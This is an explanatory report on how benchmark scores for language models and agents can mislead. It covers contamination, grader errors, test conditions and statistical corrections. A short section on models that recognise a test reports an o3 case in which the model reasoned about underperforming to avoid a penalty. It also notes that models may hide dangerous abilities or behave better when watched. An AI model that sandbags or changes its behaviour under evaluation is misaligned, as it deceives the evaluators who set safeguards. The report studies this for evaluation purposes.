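Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database and graded the results. Chen couldn't reproduce the 4,320 runs exactly because the company serving the models offered no way to fix the models' versions or random choices. Two findings suggest that the replay was faithful. All 33,402 responses from the simulated tools matched the originals character for character. In the 137 runs that had stopped at the step limit, which the side effect couldn't have affected, the replay gave the same database verdicts as the original grading.

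The correction lowered overall success from 94.3% to 65.5% by turning 1,244 passes into fails.

| Agent | Original score | Corrected score | Fall in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 33.6 (20.4 to 46.9) |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 24.5 (12.8 to 36.3) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 24.0 (13.6 to 34.4) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 33.1 (24.6 to 41.5) |

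After the correction, the DeepSeek model fell from first place to third, and Qwen3.7-Plus took the lead. Qwen3.7-Plus is 8.8 points ahead of the DeepSeek model, with an interval from 2.0 to 15.6, so that difference is probably real for tasks like these. Its 1.2-point lead over Qwen3.8-Max is well within chance, so either of those two could be the better model.

The intervals are wide because there were only 30 different tasks and the effect varied greatly among them. The median task's success rate fell by 19 points, but the rates for nine tasks fell by more than 40. A different selection of tasks could have given a much larger or smaller error with the same faulty harness.

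The side effect can contaminate run records as well as scores. Chen cites a report by a τ-bench user who examined 2,334 public records of airline runs. In 1,523 of them (65.3%), the grader had added the reference solution's actions to the end of the agent's own. In 58 records, the full reference solution appeared although the agent had used no tools. A reviewer who relied on the combined record could credit the agent with the grader's work. Chen avoided this problem by replaying only the actions logged while the agent was working.

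## Experiments that change the questions or the test conditions

A benchmark score can fail to measure the intended ability even when every answer is graded correctly. For example, a model may have memorised the answers, or an agent may fail a task because it runs out of memory halfway through. Regrading can't detect these flaws, so researchers change one thing about the training data, the questions or the test conditions and compare the scores, though it is hard to change only one thing.

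### Training with and without the test questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives it as one of the reasons for abandoning that benchmark. The most direct way to measure the effect of contamination is to train one copy of a model with the test questions and another without them.

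*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of contamination by training two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One copy trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks. The contaminated copy's average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for the clean copy. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the contaminated copy scored 40.0% and the clean copy 21.7%, but both scored 77.5% on another competition, AMC 2023.

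*Olmo 3* (2025) compares two versions of a late training stage of the open model Olmo 3, one with contaminated material and one without. Removing that material substantially lowered the score on some benchmarks, including the reading test DROP. It made no difference on a set of LeetCode programming problems, where the model scored close to zero even with contamination. The DROP result may overstate memorisation, because the developers also removed more than 60,000 of the benchmark's training examples, which are legitimate practice material.

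### Fresh questions

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, so they change the questions instead. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K. No model could have trained on them. Scores were up to 8% lower than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every model size. Scores for the leading models of the time fell little or not at all.

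A drop like this could also mean that the new problems are harder. Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones.
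- Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets.

These checks are imprecise. The difference between 4.07 and 4.36 could be due to chance with only 14 people, and models that old solve few such problems in either set. If anything, GSM1k seems slightly easier than GSM8K, which would make the measured drops too small. One likely reason is that the team discarded every problem on which a second solver disagreed with the first, so GSM1k should have fewer wrong answers in its answer key.

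Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions also tended to have larger drops, which is a sign of memorisation that doesn't depend on difficulty. But contamination explained only part of their scores. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

### Altered, reworded and newer questions

Writing a new benchmark is expensive, so researchers often alter an existing one. DeepSWE consists of 113 programming tasks that, according to Epoch AI, its creators wrote from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for instance by demanding lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

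The paper suggests that the models have overfitted to familiar tasks. But two models losing 13.3 and 15.8 points is also what one would expect if the alterations simply made the tasks harder. If a model's drop is $d$, the part due to familiarity is $c$ and the part due to extra difficulty is $h$, then

$$d = c + h.$$

One model's drop is not enough to estimate $c$ and $h$ separately. A model of similar ability that has never seen the original tasks has $c = 0$, so its drop estimates $h$, and subtracting that from another model's drop estimates the other model's $c$. The comparison did not include such a model. If the alterations alone lowered every model's score by 13.3 points, familiarity would explain none of DeepSeek's drop and only 2.5 points of Kimi's, which could easily be chance with 89 tasks.

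Rewording has the same problem. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) reports that a model's score on MMLU fell from 82% to 64% when the questions were paraphrased, and treats the drop as strong evidence of contamination. But a paraphrase can also lower scores by being less clear than the original or losing a detail that the answer depends on, and some models may be more sensitive to wording than others. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) rewrote test items for models that convert text into numbers representing its meaning. In English, the rankings before and after had an average Kendall correlation of 0.555, so only about 78% of pairs of models kept their order. Rankings from repeated rewrites of the same kind agreed more closely with one another, so chance in the rewriting isn't the main cause of the changes in order.

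Comparing a model's scores on older and newer questions can test for contamination without rewriting any questions. A model can't have trained on questions published after its release, so a lower score on those may indicate contamination, though they may also be harder. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came out between the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and the copy trained on clean examples scored 29.2% on the 2024 questions and 21.7% on the 2025 ones. The 2024 questions may have leaked into the original model's training data, or the 2025 questions may have been harder. With 30 questions in each competition, the gap is also only about two questions. Testing models released at different times would help separate these explanations, because contamination should lower each model's score on questions published after its own cutoff date, whereas harder questions would lower every model's score from the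 same date.

The most convincing alterations make a task's instructions conflict with what the model may have memorized. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. 23% of Kimi K3.1's attempts included requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with none of its predecessor's. A capable model might guess some requirements from the task, but neither guessing nor added difficulty explains why Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after the researchers edited a task file to contradict it.

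### How much a leaked question is worth

Finding leaked questions doesn't show how much they raised the score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which have had only the first stage of training, on 20 benchmarks. It let the models keep writing after answering a question and checked whether the extra text contained other test questions with their answers. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval problems with their reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example".

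The paper then counted every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This is a worst-case correction, like counting every suspicious pass as a fail. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, includes ERNIE's results on the questions it did not reproduce. Those results suggest that it could have solved many of the leaked questions anyway.

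| Benchmark | Questions leaked | Original score | Score with leaked questions counted as wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

If ERNIE would have solved 86% of the leaked GSM8K questions without having seen them, the leak added about 5 points to its score, rather than 74. The true effect was probably larger than 5 points, because training data that contained 80% of the test probably contained much of the rest. ERNIE originally led the next model by 5.2 points, so we can't tell from this evidence whether it should rank first or last.

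When an agent can look up answers during a test, blocking access to them gives a better estimate of its score without them than counting the runs that used them as failures. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful runs. Counting those runs as failures would have cut its score from 87.1% to about 32%. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the score fell to 73.0%, so the model could apparently work out about three-quarters of the fixes it had been looking up. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Restricting internet access may also have cut off legitimate documentation, in which case the drops overstate how much the leaked fixes raised the scores.

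A benchmark may still have other flaws if its scores stay the same after such a change. In a benchmark of brain-tumour scans, *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) removed test images that duplicated training images, and it warns that people routinely take an unchanged score as proof that the benchmark was sound. An unchanged score shows only that the duplicates weren't raising it. The remaining images might still be too easy, or too similar to the training images to test how a model would do at another hospital.

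### The ImageNet replication

The best-studied case of mistaking a change in difficulty for something else comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected candidate images from Flickr and showed each to at least ten paid workers, who selected the images that matched a given label. They then chose new images whose selection frequencies (the share of workers who selected each image) matched those of the originals.

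Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

Overfitting to the old images was the obvious suspect. If it were the cause, the latest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. They lost slightly less. A model's accuracy on the new images followed the line

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{original} - 20.2,$$

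so models scoring 70% and 80% on the old test would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new one. Their order stays the same and the gap between them grows by a point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. They showed how much difficulty could matter by selecting images from the same candidates in three ways.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
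|---|---|---|
| Match the original selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Require a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

The matched images had an average selection frequency of 73%, compared with 71% for the originals, so they should have been about as easy, but models scored lower on them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the discrepancy to the matching.

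They explain it with two piles of coins. Every coin in the first pile always lands heads, and every coin in the second is fair. Flip each coin ten times, and a few of the fair ones will land heads every time. Those coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of their next flips will be tails. Ten workers' votes are similarly noisy. Most Flickr candidates matched their labels less well than the ImageNet images, which had already been filtered. A candidate with a high score was therefore more likely to have got it by chance than an ImageNet image with the same score.

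In a simplified model of the process, if $n$ workers judge each image, the share of the new test set that has the intended distribution of selection frequencies is

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the candidates' true frequencies are spread. The rest of the set looks like the unfiltered candidates. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, ten workers give 71% and forty give 91%, so more votes reduce the bias but never remove it.

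Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replication's. Adjusting for these measurements cut the accuracy drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points, and modelling the remaining noise cut it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. About 8 of the 11.7 points had come from the way the replication selected its images. The rest could reflect overfitting or other small differences between the two sets.

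As a further check, they reran the original matching with five workers' votes instead of ten, and the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if their explanation is right. Anyone who builds a parallel test can avoid the mistake by checking the match with measurements that weren't used to select the items. The timed test for GSM1k was a check of this kind, although 14 people were too few to detect a small difference.

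### When rankings survive

The ImageNet replication changed every score but barely affected the order of the models. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *Don't Label Twice*, argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that this is typical of the ImageNet era, and that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. In his most extreme example, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

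Those designs had all learned from the same data, but language models learn from different and mostly undisclosed data, so some are better prepared for a given test than others. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who crammed for the exam and beats a better one who didn't. He proposes giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) found in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that benchmarks for similar skills ranked models inconsistently when the models were tested as released, and more consistently after this training.

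*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) got a similar result with a form of practice that needs no separate training data. Model rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, disagreed before practice and agreed much better afterwards. Rankings that already agreed on two tests still agreed after practice, so practice doesn't seem to reorder models arbitrarily.

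Giving models equal practice is a good way to find the best starting point for further training. It is less useful to a customer who will use a model as released, with whatever preparation the developer gave it.

Hardt also warns that rankings are less stable when a benchmark combines many different tasks into one ranking. Adding weak models to some popular benchmarks of this kind can change the order of the leading models.

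### Memory, time and tools

An agent's success can depend on the limits of its computing environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting held each task to the benchmark's recommended resources and killed the environment as soon as it used more. The loosest had no cap, and its success rate was 6 percentage points higher than the strictest setting's.

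Fewer crashes do not fully explain the difference, because most of the crashes did not affect the score. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest setting to 0.5% without a cap. Tripling the allowance cut errors by 3.7 points but changed the success rate by no more than chance, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. The extra resources let the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

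The strict memory limit is therefore partly a flaw, because killing an agent over a momentary spike in memory use measures nothing of interest. But it also makes the benchmark a different test, one that rewards economical solutions, which an evaluator might want. The choice of limit can also favour particular models. On one statistical task, some models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages and run out of memory under tight limits, while others write the mathematics from scratch and finish.

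Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed allowance of computing resources and a higher cutoff, set close enough that any difference between scores at the two levels could be due to chance. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until evaluators document and match their settings. The effect of extra resources varies by benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

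Detecting a small effect of test conditions requires many runs under each condition, because scores vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used.

Other restrictions usually lower scores too, as the missing software packages on the cybersecurity benchmark did. Kirgis and colleagues also report that when time limits cut runs short, a small gain in an agent's efficiency can produce a large difference in accuracy. In cybersecurity tests, agents' success rates keep rising as they process more text, by about the same amount for each tenfold increase, so a success rate applies only to a given text budget.

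Using the same scaffold for every model can still put some models at a disadvantage. Kirgis and colleagues note that developers' later training can make models perform worse in open-source scaffolds, presumably because that training used other tools. An evaluator who picks one scaffold for fairness may therefore favour the models that suit it. Testing each model in both the common scaffold and its developer's own would show how much the choice of scaffold affects the results.

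Sometimes the environment doesn't work at all. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved.

### Models that recognise a test

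A model may also change its behaviour because it recognises that it is being tested. In the o3 case that Schoen and colleagues published in 2025 and Kirgis and colleagues catalogued, the model reasoned that doing too well would bring a penalty. In another run, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly.

Schoen and colleagues found these cases by reading the model's written reasoning. Such reasoning can reveal an intention, but the second case shows that the intention doesn't always affect the answer, and a model might underperform without writing down why. Measuring the effect on the score requires an experiment. Evaluators can give a model the same questions with and without a warning that a high score will have unwelcome consequences. If accuracy is 80% without the warning and 65% with it, the warning lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points. The warning has to be the only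 difference, because a longer or more confusing prompt could lower accuracy by itself.

The direction of the effect matters most in safety tests. A model looks safer than it is if it hides its ability in a test of dangerous skills, which makes its score too low, or behaves better than usual in a test of conduct, which makes its score too high.

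## Estimating the true score from a checked sample

Auditors can rarely check every item or run in a benchmark, but they can check a random sample of runs and use it to estimate how often the grader is wrong, correct the score and put an interval around the result. Every correction depends on assumptions about the unchecked runs, and a wrong assumption can move the score in the wrong direction.

### How many items to check

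Suppose experts check 100 randomly chosen items and find no errors. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of this result is $(1-e)^{100}$, which is 5% when $e$ is about 3%. The true error rate could therefore still be about 3%. For $n$ items with no errors, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 items with no errors.

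If the experts find 5 errors in 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. In a benchmark of 1,500 items, that is a range of about 25 to 170 bad items. The interval's width depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the benchmark size, unless the sample covers a large part of the benchmark.

Correcting a score requires the false-fail rate $m$, measured on attempts that really solved the task, and the false-pass rate $a$, measured on attempts that did not. If an agent solves 90% of tasks, a sample of 200 attempts will contain about 180 that solved the task and 20 that did not. Finding no false passes among those 20 still allows a false-pass rate of 14%. However, the rate that is harder to measure also affects the score less, because it applies to fewer attempts. Even a 14% false-pass rate would add only 1.4 points to this agent's score.

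Repeated runs of the same task add less information than runs of different tasks. A flaw in a task will affect most of its runs, so checking 100 runs of 20 tasks may reveal little more than checking one run of each.

### Correcting with the grader's error rates

The reported score $q$ depends on the true success rate $p$ through the formula given earlier, which rearranges to

$$q = a + (1-a-m)p.$$

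Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-m}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models used as judges.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,200 tasks. Auditors check 200 of them at random, and the grader passes 58% of the other 1,000. The auditors find that the agent solved 120 of the 200 tasks, of which the grader failed 12, so $m$ is 10%. Of the 80 unsolved tasks, the grader passed 4, so $a$ is 5%. The corrected score is

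$$p = \frac{0.58-0.05}{1-0.05-0.10} = 62.4\%.$$

The interval has to allow for chance in all three inputs. If the auditors checked $n_1$ solved and $n_0$ unsolved attempts, and the grader alone marked $n$ others, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(1-a-m)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{n_0} + p^2\,\frac{m(1-m)}{n_1}\right].$$

Here that gives 62.4%, plus or minus 5.7 points. Almost half of the variance comes from the false-fail rate, so checking more solved attempts would reduce the uncertainty more than checking more unsolved ones. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add one success and one failure to each count, so that an error rate of zero in the sample isn't treated as certain.

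An ordinary confidence interval around the uncorrected score doesn't allow for the bias. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with $a$ at 30% and $m$ at 10% that marked 1,000 responses. The ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected interval, which used 200 responses checked by people, contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

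### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference takes the grader's average over all the items and adds the average of the human verdict minus the grader's on the checked ones. It doesn't require separate estimates of the two error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the checked items out of the grader's average, which usually makes little difference.

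In the example, people passed 60% of the 200 checked tasks and the grader passed 56%, so the average difference is 4 points. Adding it to the grader's 58% on the other tasks gives 62.0%, plus or minus 4.9 points.

A refined version decides how much weight to give the grader. It starts from the human average on the checked items and adjusts it by a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the grader's averages on the unchecked and checked items:

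$$p = 60\% + \lambda\,(58\% - 56\%).$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. Here, $\lambda = 0.69$ minimises the variance and gives an estimate of 61.4%, plus or minus 4.4 points.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, there is a simpler route to the same number. In the sample, 108 of the 112 tasks that the grader passed were really solved, and so were 12 of the 88 that it failed. Across all 1,200 tasks, the grader passed 692 and failed 508. Applying the two rates from the sample gives

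$$\frac{692 \times \frac{108}{112} + 508 \times \frac{12}{88}}{1{,}200} = 61.4\%.$$

This form also works when auditors check passes and fails at different rates, for instance because there are few fails and they want to read all of them.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's verdicts on 1,000 tasks, uncorrected | 58.0% | ±3.1, ignoring the bias |
| Human verdicts on 200 tasks only | 60.0% | ±6.8 |
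| Rogan–Gladen | 62.4% | ±5.7 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 62.0% | ±4.9 |
| Prediction-powered, with the best $\lambda$ | 61.4% | ±4.4 |

These margins treat the tasks as a sample from a wider set of similar ones. If only the score on these 1,200 tasks matters, the grader's average over them has no sampling error, so the only uncertainty is in the human-minus-grader difference. The plain prediction-powered estimate is then 61.7%, plus or minus 3.5 points.

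### Choosing between the methods

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the plain prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate unless the grader is perfect. The version with the best $\lambda$ has a variance at least as small as either. These results assume that the checked items are a random sample of the ones being scored, which auditors can ensure by drawing the sample themselves.

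Rogan–Gladen is better when the checked items come from outside the evaluation being corrected. Lee and colleagues point out that it requires only the grader's error rates to be the same in both sets. The prediction-powered estimate also requires the average difference to be the same, and this difference changes with the share of tasks the system solves. For example, if a grader has $a$ at 5% and $m$ at 10%, an old audit of a system that solved 80% of tasks would show an average difference of 7 points. A new system that solves 40% would get a reported score of 39%. Adding the old difference gives 46%, which is 6 points too high, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 40%.

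Auditors could also ignore the grader and estimate the score from the human verdicts alone. Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan–Gladen is more precise than this, given the same number of human checks and unlimited automatic verdicts. If the grader is equally accurate on solved and unsolved attempts, it has to be right at least 85% of the time. A grader that is right 90% of the time improves precision only when the true score is between about 17% and 83%. Outside that range, the human verdicts vary so little that the correction adds more noise than the extra data removes.

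Many language-model judges fall short of this standard. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen estimator to give a better estimate than the human votes alone. The small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on three pairs of Chatbot Arena models, with human votes for a tenth of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 votes per pair. The average 90% interval for a win rate was 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with the plain prediction-powered estimate, and 27 to 30 with the best $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues don't compare these with intervals from the human votes alone, but the usual formula gives a width of about 23 to 26 points for that many votes, so the judges added nothing useful in this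 case, even with the best method.

When human checks are very scarce, some bias may be worth accepting. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human checks, so that a few unlucky checks can't produce an absurd error rate. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when responses were also grouped by the judge's confidence. However, the estimate is biased if the range excludes the true error rate. Collecting 10% more human checks should give about the same improvement as the 9% without this risk.

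All these methods treat the human verdict as correct. If reviewers make mistakes, those mistakes carry over into the corrected score, and the interval doesn't account for them.

### When the correction fails

Rogan–Gladen divides by $1-a-m$, so it becomes unstable when the grader accepts wrong answers almost as often as right ones. If $a$ and $m$ are both 40%, the divisor is 0.2, and an error of 2 points in the reported score becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected one. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with such a grader, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as prediction-powered intervals with the best $\lambda$. The prediction-powered method is more stable because $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as the grader gets worse, so the estimate approaches the average of the human checks.

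At the extreme, a grader gives every run the same verdict. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee chain in Singapore. An automatic gate was supposed to flag bad conversations. It flagged none in one batch of 100, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. If the gate passes every conversation, good or bad, $q$ and $a$ are both 1 and $m$ is 0, so the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero.

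No formula can recover the true rate from a grader's verdicts alone if they are all the same. A prediction-powered estimate would still be valid, but it would equal the average of the human verdicts. In this case the auditors could also have repaired the grader. The language model behind the gate had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate did not use those notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule.

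Comparing two systems is even riskier, because a grader may make different errors on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was poor at marking Qwen's answers ($1-a-m$ = 0.38) and almost useless at marking Gemma's ($1-a-m$ = 0.09).

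| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate checks | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the result worse than no correction, and the problem can't be seen from its interval. Only the prediction-powered estimate has the right sign, but its interval narrowly misses the true value. With a judge this weak, that estimate depends mostly on the human-checked answers, so it was probably too high because those answers happened to favour Gemma.

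The paper recommends estimating $1-a-m$ separately for each system and checking whether the values differ. A small difference doesn't prove that the systems can safely share a correction. On mathematics questions, the same two models were 0.3 points apart, and the judge's accuracy on the two differed by no more than chance could explain. The shared correction still gave Gemma a deficit of 8.9 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6. Anyone comparing systems should therefore check a sample of runs from each.

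### Three corrections of one BIRD score

Even with a measured rate of wrong answer keys, the direction of a correction can depend on an assumption about which verdicts are wrong. Zhu and colleagues wrote a model report for BIRD, the database-query benchmark, to show how authors could disclose such a flaw. The leading agent's reported score was 74.9%, and a check of about 500 examples had found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. (A later audit that also counted unclear questions found problems in over half.)

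With $e$ as the share of wrong keys, Zhu and colleagues calculate the true score as

$$e + (1-2e)q = 0.1165 + 0.767 \times 0.749 = 69.1\%.$$

This is correct if 11.65% of the passes and 11.65% of the fails are wrong. There are about three times as many passes as fails, so the correction lowers the score: it removes 8.7 points of false passes and adds back only 2.9 points of false fails.

A different assumption is that the grader misjudges 11.65% of the attempts that solved the task and 11.65% of those that did not. This is the symmetric error model, with $a = m = e$. In that model, $e + (1-2e)p$ gives the reported score from the true one, so finding the true score means inverting the formula:

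$$p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e} = \frac{0.749-0.1165}{0.767} = 82.5\%.$$

Zhu and colleagues' formula looks like this model applied in the wrong direction, with the reported score in place of the true one.

One could also assume that a wrong key always rejects a right answer and never accepts a wrong one. Then $a$ is zero, $m$ is 11.65%, and the true score is $0.749/0.8835 = 84.8\%$.

| Assumption | Corrected score | Implied share of passes that are wrong | Implied share of fails that are wrong |
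|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and fails are equally often wrong | 69.1% | 11.65% | 11.65% |
| Solved and unsolved attempts are equally often misjudged | 82.5% | 2.7% | 38% |
| Wrong keys only reject right answers | 84.8% | 0% | 39% |

Reviewers could use the last two columns to test the assumptions with little work. In a random sample of 50 of the agent's fails, they should find about 6 false fails if the 69.1% estimate is right and about 19 if either of the others is. To tell 82.5% from 84.8%, they would need to read passes. By the rule of three, ruling out a 2.7% error rate would take a sample of more than 100 passes, all of them correct.

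The lowest scores on the leaderboard are evidence against two of the assumptions. An agent that does nothing scores 0% in the model report, but by Zhu and colleagues' formula it would have solved 11.65% of the tasks. Under the symmetric model, the grader passes 11.65% of all wrong answers, so hardly any agent could score much less than that, yet an old model called T5-Base scores 6.3%. Wrong keys therefore pass few of a weak system's wrong answers, presumably because an arbitrary wrong query rarely gives the same result as the annotator's wrong query.

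A strong agent may share more of the annotators' mistakes, so its false-pass rate could be higher. But the re-grading of 16 agents described earlier raised 12 of their scores, which also suggests that most of BIRD's reported scores are too low. An upward correction is therefore more plausible for the leading agent, but only reading its passes and fails would show whether it is right.

Zhu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 66.8% to 71.4%, which excludes the other two estimates. The interval accounts for sampling error in the 1,534 test questions but treats the share of wrong keys, 11.65%, as exact. That share was estimated from about 500 checked examples and could be between 8.8% and 14.5%. Over that range, the symmetric estimate moves from 80.2% to 85.1%. Including this uncertainty would widen the interval, but the wider interval would still leave out the much larger uncertainty about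 which assumption is right.

A wrong answer key can change the grade only on the 11.65% of questions that have one. If that share is right and the grader has no other faults, the true score on the benchmark must lie between 63.3% and 86.6%, whichever way the wrong keys bias the result.

### Bounds for unresolved runs

If the evidence from $N$ runs supports $P$ passes and leaves $U$ runs unresolved, counting the unresolved runs first as failures and then as successes gives

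$$\frac{P}{N} \le p \le \frac{P+U}{N}.$$

*AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) uses these bounds to report on agents that handle refunds, permissions and documents. Of 30 completed runs, 23 passed, 2 failed and 5 were unresolved, so the bounds are 76.7% and 93.3%. Leaving out the unresolved runs would give 23 out of 25, or 92%, which is close to the upper bound. That figure is right only if the unresolved runs succeeded as often as the others.

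The bounds hold only if the settled verdicts are correct and each unresolved run had a definite outcome, success or failure. Gao's five cases may not meet the second condition. In those runs the agent needed a clarifying reply that never came, and the task didn't define what document it should produce without one. The evaluator would have to define success for such cases before the bounds could apply to the agent's success rate.

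The bounds show how much the missing evidence could change the result for these 30 runs. Gao also stresses that they are not a confidence interval, and adding more runs with the same gaps would not narrow them. To allow for chance as well, an evaluator can take the lower end of a confidence interval around the lower bound and the upper end of one around the upper bound. For Gao's figures, that gives a range from about 59% to 98%.

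### Varying the assumed error rates

If nobody has measured the grader's error rates, an evaluator can still calculate how much they could change the result. Epidemiologists call this quantitative bias analysis and use it when, for example, medical records misclassify some patients and nobody can re-examine them all. They choose a plausible range for each error rate, correct the result for every combination of rates, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

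Suppose a model scores 45% on a test of dangerous skills, and its developer adds safeguards once the true success rate reaches 50%. The table gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate of that rate for a range of error rates.

| | No false fails | $m = 10\%$ | $m = 20\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false passes | 45.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| $a = 5\%$ | 42.1% | 47.1% | 53.3% |
| $a = 10\%$ | 38.9% | 43.8% | 50.0% |

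The model could be at or above the threshold if the grader rejects 10% of successful attacks, and it almost certainly is if the grader rejects 20% and rarely passes failed attacks. The developer therefore needs to know the false-fail rate, and should use the audit to check runs the grader marked as failed.

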